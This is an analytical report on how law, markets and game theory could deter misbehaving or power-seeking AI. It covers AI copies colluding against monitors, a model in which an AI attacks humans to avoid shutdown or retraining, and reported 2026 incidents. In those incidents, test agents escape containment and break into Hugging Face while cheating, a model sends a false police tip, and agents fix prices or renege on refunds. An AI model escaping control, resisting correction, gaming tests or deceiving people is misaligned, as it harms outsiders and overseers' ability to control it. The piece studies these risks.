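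Thorstad replies that this count is weak evidence about real systems. If a designer replaced the single shutdown outcome with a hundred harmless ones, such as counting different numbers of sheep, the same reasoning would predict that most agents would count sheep. There are also many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the road than to help her, but an ordinary person is still unlikely to harm her, because upbringing does not instill values at random. Training does not give AI systems random values either.

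This is a convincing objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It leaves open whether catastrophic power-seeking is likely, and Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments have not shown that it is. A catastrophe also might not require a wide range of systems to seek power. If each of 100 independent systems had a 1% chance of seeking power, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would. Any that did would still have to get past the other systems and the people using them, so the outcome would depend on how well the constraints worked.

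### Insiders who could defect

Employees often expose their company's frauds, and an AI system that does the work of many employees could remove this check. Suppose 200 employees know of a crime, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that somebody reports it is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%.

If 200 copies of one AI system do the same work and all make the same decision, the chance is 1%. The real difference between employees and AI copies would be smaller, because employees influence one another and copies with different instructions may disagree.

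The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes how AI could weaken a check on illegal orders in the American government. Soldiers and civil servants have strong reasons to resist such orders because they have their own values, a duty to obey the law and less legal protection than the president. But developers could build AI systems that obey without question. These systems would not fear prison or worry about their later careers, and they could act together faster than anyone could follow. The paper proposes that Congress approve each use of AI in certain high-risk areas, which might include criminal investigations and domestic military deployments.

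This danger exists even if the AI does not seek power itself. A company or government that replaces its staff with obedient AI systems loses the people who might have exposed its wrongdoing, so the constraints on ordinary power-seeking organisations weaken too. Developers could instead build AI systems that refuse illegal orders or report them. Such systems might report wrongdoing more reliably than employees who fear dismissal.

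Whether AI systems would inform on one another depends on how easily they could collude. People find it hard to coordinate in secret, and many military coups fail because officers who plan to break their oaths have little reason to trust each other. Copies of one AI system would have far more in common than any group of officers. It is unclear whether making AI systems more cooperative would make people safer, since the systems might also cooperate better with each other.

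### An enforcer stronger than the offender

Companies have no obvious way to become more powerful than humanity. Each employs a small share of the population, and its staff only partly share its aims. Governments may be a fairer comparison for the most capable AI systems because they are the most powerful organisations people have built. They are also one reason no company has a nuclear arsenal.

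The record of states is less reassuring than that of companies. Governments have caused enormous disasters, built nuclear weapons and apparently come close to using them several times. No government has ruled everyone, and none has lasted forever. But coalitions against the strongest state have often failed, and the Security Council cannot act against its permanent members. If Grace's argument used states instead of companies, it would give much weaker grounds for expecting someone to stop the offender.

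Critics of Grace also argue that developers will keep building more capable systems, so one will eventually be able to overpower humanity even if the first ones can't. This doesn't follow if human defences improve too. Only 168 Spanish soldiers began the conquest of the Inca Empire, and fewer soldiers with modern weapons could probably have done it. Yet no soldier today could take over even a small city alone, because everyone else's weapons have improved too. People will similarly learn from earlier AI systems, and they can use some systems to monitor others.

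This is a good answer to the claim that takeover is inevitable, but it assumes that defences improve as fast as AI does. Laws and institutions may improve much more slowly, and AI monitors help only if they don't collude with the systems they watch. People could also lose control without a takeover and without anyone breaking a law. They might still legally own the whole economy but find it harder each year to get the results they want from it.

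Hanson expects many suppliers to compete. If several companies run systems of similar ability, each system will face others about as capable as itself, and comparing it to a lone superintelligence is much less apt. Several companies do now sell models of similar ability. But millions of agents may be copies of only a few models. As with states, if the copies of one model held a third of all power and acted together, more than half of the remaining power would have to combine to outweigh them.

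In an earlier exchange, Hanson argued that research on employers and their agents had not found that smarter agents are worse for their employers. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers. *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, lists monarchs whose advisers betrayed them. Richard III deposed the young Edward V of England, whom he was supposed to protect, and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days.

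One reader commented on the post that a list of betrayals proves little unless child rulers fell more often than adult ones. That is a fair criticism of the examples, but it doesn't refute the reply's main point. Economists mostly study agents in places where courts punish serious abuses, so Hanson's evidence applies to AI systems only if institutions or rivals could detect and punish their abuses. Dyck and colleagues estimate that human institutions miss most corporate frauds, and the people who commit those frauds are no cleverer than the investigators.

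### Time to respond

The American courts took five years to order remedies for Google's search contracts, and the coalition that freed Kuwait needed almost seven months. Delays of that length could matter much more with AI. If power-seekers in the growth formula had a 10% advantage every month instead of every year, five years of litigation would make them, relative to everyone else,

1.10⁶⁰ = 304

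times as powerful, and a court would have to remove 99.7% of their power to restore the starting ratio.

Rapid growth through AI may be impossible. An AI system might design a factory in an hour, but it would still have to wait for permits, builders and chip deliveries. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the speed of human, organisational and institutional change limits how fast AI can spread through the economy. They want policy to concentrate on resilience, society's ability to cope with harms that nobody foresaw. If they are right, governments have more time to respond than the technology's progress suggests. But regulators and courts are human organisations too, so they may also be slow to change.

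An AI developer can also shut off a model on its own computers within minutes, which is faster than almost any response in the historical record. Nobody could have stopped Standard Oil that quickly. A shutdown works only if someone notices the misconduct and the developer accepts the lost revenue. It fails if the system has already copied itself to computers the developer doesn't control.

### Knowing which AI acted

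To punish an AI system, a court must first know which one committed the offence. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheaper agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because an agent had used a default password to get into a defence contractor's connection and the home network has been using it. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the agent that approved the connection.

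To deal with such a case, the law would need two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity ties each AI action to a human who may be responsible for it, much as banks have to know who their customers are. "Thick" identity identifies the AI agents themselves by grouping the copies and sub-agents that pursue the same goals. Arbel and colleagues think holding humans liable isn't enough, because owners cannot foresee or watch everything an agent does. If a Walmart employee killed people, it might be right to hold Walmart liable as well, but the employee could have prevented the deaths most easily.

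A penalty does not deter an offender if it falls on someone else. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she can misbehave freely. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes. Copies of an AI system could resemble either pair. Deleting one copy might defeat that copy's purpose, or it might not matter because other copies carry on with the same goal.

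California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to assess the risk that a model will evade their control, but it does not specify how to attribute the evasion when one model runs as millions of copies and creates sub-agents.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. It would need a secure digital certificate to act, so each action could be traced to an identifiable owner. The proposal relies on self-interest to produce thick identity. An AI manager has reason to choose carefully which agents it gives control to, because agents with different goals might use up the A-corp's money and computing power. A-corps that choose badly should run out of resources. Those that survive should each pursue a consistent set of goals, so fines that threaten those goals should deter them.

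The weakness is that competition would select for consistent goals, which could still be harmful. A well-organised A-corp might respond more predictably to fines but also be better at avoiding them or at influencing its regulator. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough companies to adopt the system voluntarily, so the law would have to require it. Criminals who run AI systems on their own computers would still have good reason to stay outside it. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for a complete ban on businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would be useful mostly for crime.

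### Giving AI systems something to lose

Identifying an AI system will not help deter it if it has nothing to lose. Under current law, AI systems are property, so their owners may delete or retrain them at will, and usually have a commercial reason to do so when a system pursues goals of its own. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this could trap people and a capable, partly misaligned AI in conflict.

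Each side in their model can attack the other or ignore it. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. The AI attacks by doing whatever would stop people from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are as follows, with the AI's first.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

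If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking either way, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if they had ignored each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because an AI system that expects its owner to delete it anyway has nothing left for a court to take.

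Giving the AI a right not to be deleted helps only in some cases. Suppose that with this right, when people exploit the AI and it obeys, its payoff is 1,500 and theirs is 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting back, which would give it 1,000, and people prefer exploiting the AI to ignoring it, which would give them 3,000. But if the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right could work, because people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, which would leave them with less than 3,000. Even where the right could work, people would be tempted to withdraw it later because it lowers their payoff, and the AI would have reason to expect that.

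The two sides also could not rely on a peace agreement, because no court would remain to enforce it if one side destroyed the other.

Salib and Goldstein therefore want the law to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3 and both can trade again, whereas an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack. The AI would also own property that a court could take, so ordinary fines would start to deter it.

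In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asks whether reputation could do the same without new rights, since people keep many promises that are too small to sue over. Salib answers that reputation works best in close communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. He adds that any money in an AI's digital wallet currently belongs by default to the AI's owner, who can take it at any time.

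The figure of 1,667 trades assumes that a trade years from now is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed. With enough discounting, however, no number of trades is enough. Let δ be the value today of a payoff that arrives one trade later, as in the cartel condition. Trading for ever is then worth

3 ÷ (1 − δ),

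which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, a 20% chance each year that the arrangement will end is enough to make attacking more attractive. Real trades could be much more frequent or valuable than this, so the exact threshold means little. But rights would do little to restrain an AI system that expected people to revoke them soon.

Even when both sides would gain more from trade than from war, each does better to attack if it expects the other to attack. Legal rights for AI systems can therefore make peace possible without guaranteeing it. Salib and Goldstein hope that changing the law would also show AI systems that people intend to trade.

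Research on people gives the idea some support. In one randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade between countries with peace as finding the opposite. In all these cases, though, the two sides were people with similar needs and abilities.

### When people can no longer enforce the bargain

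The bargain lasts only while people can enforce it or have something the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein accept this and limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power. People can control a weaker system without giving it rights, and a much stronger one would have no reason to honour a contract. Salib and Goldstein put current systems in the weaker group because people can turn them off. That looks less certain since AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026.

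They think the range of moderate power is wide, partly because war is wasteful. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect only 40%, so both would prefer an even split. An AI that was better than people at every task might also gain by leaving some tasks to them, as a surgeon who types quickly may still employ a typist. But that gain disappears if the AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy, and could use it more productively than people do.

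Rights might also help a system become too powerful for the bargain to constrain. It could spend its earnings on research, weapons or political influence until it had nothing to fear from people. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as not investing in weapons or politics and not improving itself without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much power a violation could bring, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet.

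The East India Company is a discouraging precedent for this plan. It also had legal duties, yet it spent its money on soldiers and political influence. Parliament was eventually able to abolish its powers because the people who ran it were in Britain. The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be control of the computers it runs on, but a system could escape that control by copying itself elsewhere.

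Salib and Goldstein reply that, in their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so rights can only delay or prevent the conflict. They accept that a delayed conflict could be worse. Their reply also depends on the conflict being a prisoner's dilemma, which they chose as their model partly because it is the hardest kind of conflict to resolve. If Thorstad is right to doubt that AI systems will seek catastrophic power, many would stay peaceful without rights, and giving them property would increase their power for little gain in safety. The proposal makes most sense for AI systems that would fight for their goals but cannot be confident of winning, and nobody yet has a reliable way to identify those systems.

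## How law and markets have handled AI misconduct so far

Courts cannot yet fine an AI system or take its property, so when an AI agent misbehaves, legal action targets the company that built or ran it. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 give a first idea of how well this works, though most of the cases are too new to have produced a judgment.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, its agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test, and no person had told them to attack anyone.

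Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits its own AI-assisted monitoring. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

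OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. It admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May, about eight weeks before the alert, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning in many other settings but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

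The agents did little to expose one another. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board, so several hundred of them did not join the attack. OpenAI describes agents that called the conduct unethical and withdrew, and some that tried to stop others from moving private data, but none that alerted its staff.

OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar conduct. In one case, an agent received a high score for copying a program it was supposed to recreate. Training can reinforce cheating within a single run, whereas markets take years to favour firms that cheat. Training can also discourage cheating, and OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. In later tests, the instructions and controls that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT cut its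 models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and courts have no comparable way to change how a company behaves.

So far, the consequences for OpenAI have come mainly from its own decisions. It isolated the model most responsible, paused some training and, in late August, was still holding back its largest planned training run. Isolating the model is the closest thing to a sanction on the AI system, but OpenAI imposed it, and the company's other models remained in use.

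Hanson expects the harm from a misbehaving AI system to fall mostly on its maker and users, but in this case much of it fell on an outside company. He also expects close testing to keep AI systems lawful, yet these agents did the damage during a test. His forecast was more accurate about what followed, since the embarrassment and the threat of legal action came quickly and OpenAI changed its practices.

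### What California is asking for

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than four months after the company admitted its role in the Hugging Face hack. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants the court to make the company change its practices and surrender any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have indeed disclosed that their models broke into real systems during tests, though that may show only that several companies took too little care.

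According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 cases of agents escaping its control during tests, but admitted to more than 80 when investigators asked. If so, outsiders had known of at most about a third of the cases. The others may have been much less serious, but nobody outside the company could have checked that before the investigation.

Bonta also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts 80 incidents against both defendants, the penalty is

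80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

Counting each of the 700 agents separately would bring the total to $3.5 million. If the court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, the total could be much higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, because each misleading communication could count as a violation.

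Taking away OpenAI's profits may be difficult because the company never sold the model that did most of the damage, which was for internal research. A court order on safeguards could matter more than the money, but it would be a behavioural remedy, and someone would have to understand OpenAI's systems well enough to tell whether the company was complying.

At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida filed its suit on 1 June 2026 and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. A company cannot easily bear personal liability on a manager's behalf, but Florida would have to show that Altman was responsible for the harm.

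### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked it to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

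Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting Claude's false homicide tip "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic also said it was changing its training. Neither account mentions a fine.

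An ordinary spam filter prevented the harm, but it did not reveal that an AI system had sent the tip. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the police would probably never have found out. The public therefore relies heavily on developers to report such incidents themselves, and the most open developer may look worse than one that never checks for them. The first cartel member to confess can escape a fine, but a developer that reports a minor incident mostly gets bad publicity.

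### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that played fictional characters and companions. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy sued the company over his suicide that February, and other families later sued too. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle several of the cases on undisclosed terms.

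Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, two years after that first lawsuit. Relatives detected the alleged harm, but could do so only after it had happened. No AI system had escaped human control or tried to gain resources. The case is therefore a test of whether the law can punish a company for a harmful product, and offers little evidence about AI that seeks resources.

It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy, and a profitable company might have survived them. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites high costs and potential liabilities from litigation. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* emphasizes development costs and reports debts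 of more than $50 million.

The people who built Character.AI had mostly been paid before its platform was auctioned. In August 2024 Google hired the company's founders and licensed its technology in a deal that press reports valued at $2.7 billion, much of which went to shareholders. In early December 2026 a buyer won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. That is less than the company's debts, so creditors will probably lose money, and any family that has not settled may have to compete with them for what remains. Becker's limit on penalties applies here because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Character.AI says the service will keep running under its new owner.

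### AI agents that fix prices

The conduct in these cases was alarming enough for someone to investigate, but AI agents in ordinary business might do harm that attracts much less attention. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents, mainly running on GPT-4, set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent could see past prices and sales and write notes for itself to use later, but could not communicate with the other.

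The market followed a standard design from earlier research. In its basic units, each product costs 1 to make. Two competing firms would charge about 1.47, while two firms acting as a single monopolist would charge about 1.92 and each earn roughly 50% more profit. The agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit, and nobody told them to collude. They soon settled on prices above the competitive level.

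Small changes in the agents' instructions affected their prices. When Fish and colleagues reminded them that a lower price usually sells more, the agents charged less, though still more than the competitive level. Further tests suggested that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid starting a price war. Human cartel members rely on the same fear, but they usually need meetings to agree on a price. Without an agreement, prosecutors have no cartel offence to charge. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, restricts pricing algorithms that competitors share, but it still requires a conspiracy or coercion.

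When AI agents can communicate, some openly form cartels. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in business, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. The company's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 ended with $8,017 on average, compared with $5,478 for the previous best model, Gemini 3 Pro. In a version with competing machines, Opus 4.6 persuaded its three rivals to charge the same prices. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay.

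The model had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it sometimes showed signs of having identified the business as a simulation, so it might behave better in a real shop with different instructions. The results also don't show that dishonesty caused the higher earnings. But the simulation had no courts and few customers who could retaliate, so nothing in it made dishonesty unprofitable.

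Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether rules reduce collusion between AI agents. The agents chose how much to produce in a simulated market where restricting output raises the price. One group had no rules, another received a written ban on collusion, and a third operated under published rules with automatic penalties. The experiment used six combinations of models, with 90 runs under each condition. Severe collusion appeared in 50% of the runs without rules and in 5.6% of those with enforced penalties. The written ban made no reliable difference.

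This is encouraging evidence for deterrence, because the agents responded to penalties much as Becker's theory predicts. But the enforcer was a program with direct access to the market's records, and its penalties reduced the agents' own profits. Real authorities catch far fewer cartels, and they would fine the company that uses the agent, which helps only if the company then changes or replaces the agent.

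Human supervision may work less predictably. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) studied AI sellers in simulated auctions. Sellers colluded more when they could message one another, and some models were more inclined to collude than others. Both oversight and urgent demands from superiors affected their behaviour. A company that presses its agents hard for profit could undo some of the benefit of supervising them.

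### Whether customers punish misconduct

Customers could constrain developers without going to court if they stopped buying models that misbehave. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives customers a way to compare models by measuring how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
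| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If customers care about cheating and can observe it, models like the last two should lose business. There seems to be no published evidence on whether they do. The tracker is only days old, and nobody appears to have linked earlier measures of misconduct to sales. A good test would be hard to design because models also differ in price, speed and ability. Researchers would have to compare similar models before and after their cheating rates were published, preferably using data on what customers paid for.

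Customers will probably punish some misconduct but not all of it. An agent that fakes a test result harms the customer who relies on its work, much as false accounts harm a lender. A business that discovers this has a reason to switch, but it may not discover it, since successful cheating looks like good work. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, harmed an outsider, and OpenAI said it did not affect customers' data or the availability of its products. Companies that break environmental laws also tend to lose little reputation, because the harm falls on people other than their customers.

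### Fines and reporting deadlines

Where customers do not punish misconduct, the law has to make it unprofitable. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers companies that develop the most advanced models and have over $500 million in yearly revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

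The maximum first fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer at the threshold. OpenAI took in roughly $13 billion in 2025, or $1 million about every 40 minutes. If a violation has a 50% chance of punishment, Becker's condition implies that this fine deters only developers who would save less than $500,000 by breaking the law. Serious safety work can easily cost more than that. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act lets regulators fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

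California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also has a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if the deception shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The false police tip would almost certainly not qualify.

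Tight deadlines would also have done little to shorten the longest delay in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI disclosed its role two days after the alert of 19 July, within both states' limits. Eight weeks had already passed because the people who saw the early signs did not grasp their importance or tell those who could have acted. A deadline that starts when a company recognises an incident can even give the company a reason not to look too closely.

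Regular inspection may help more. From 2028 an Illinois law will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. However, auditors rarely expose corporate fraud, and an AI auditor would depend on the developer for access and information. Reporting laws may deter developers more than the size of their fines suggests, because a public report can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and pressure from investors, which may together cost far more than $1 million.

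### When competition law discourages restraint

A developer that slows down for safety's sake may lose customers to rivals that don't. Suppose a six-month delay costs a company $2 billion if it acts alone, but only $500 million if all its competitors delay too. The company might be willing to delay only if the others did. But a joint delay would be an agreement among competitors to hold back a product, which cartel law forbids.

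On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

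Public statements alone look like weak evidence of a conspiracy. Companies may call for the same policy for their own reasons, and the Supreme Court has long protected competitors who jointly lobby the government. OpenAI decided on its own to pause after the Hugging Face break-in and needed no rival's consent. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend, and the possibility of triple damages gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep competitors from talking.

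If the plaintiffs proved an agreement, safety might not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful and left any change in the law to Congress. An agreement to share test results or adopt a common safety standard would be easier to defend, because it need not limit what anyone sells.

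Most of the experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. There is good reason to be cautious about exemptions, because firms exempted under the industry codes of the 1930s used that freedom to raise prices. A few leading AI developers could likewise use a safety agreement to keep out newcomers. The Justice Department can already review a proposed arrangement and state whether it intends to challenge it, but private plaintiffs could still sue. A law requiring every developer to meet the same safety conditions before training or releasing a model would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not need an agreement with one another.
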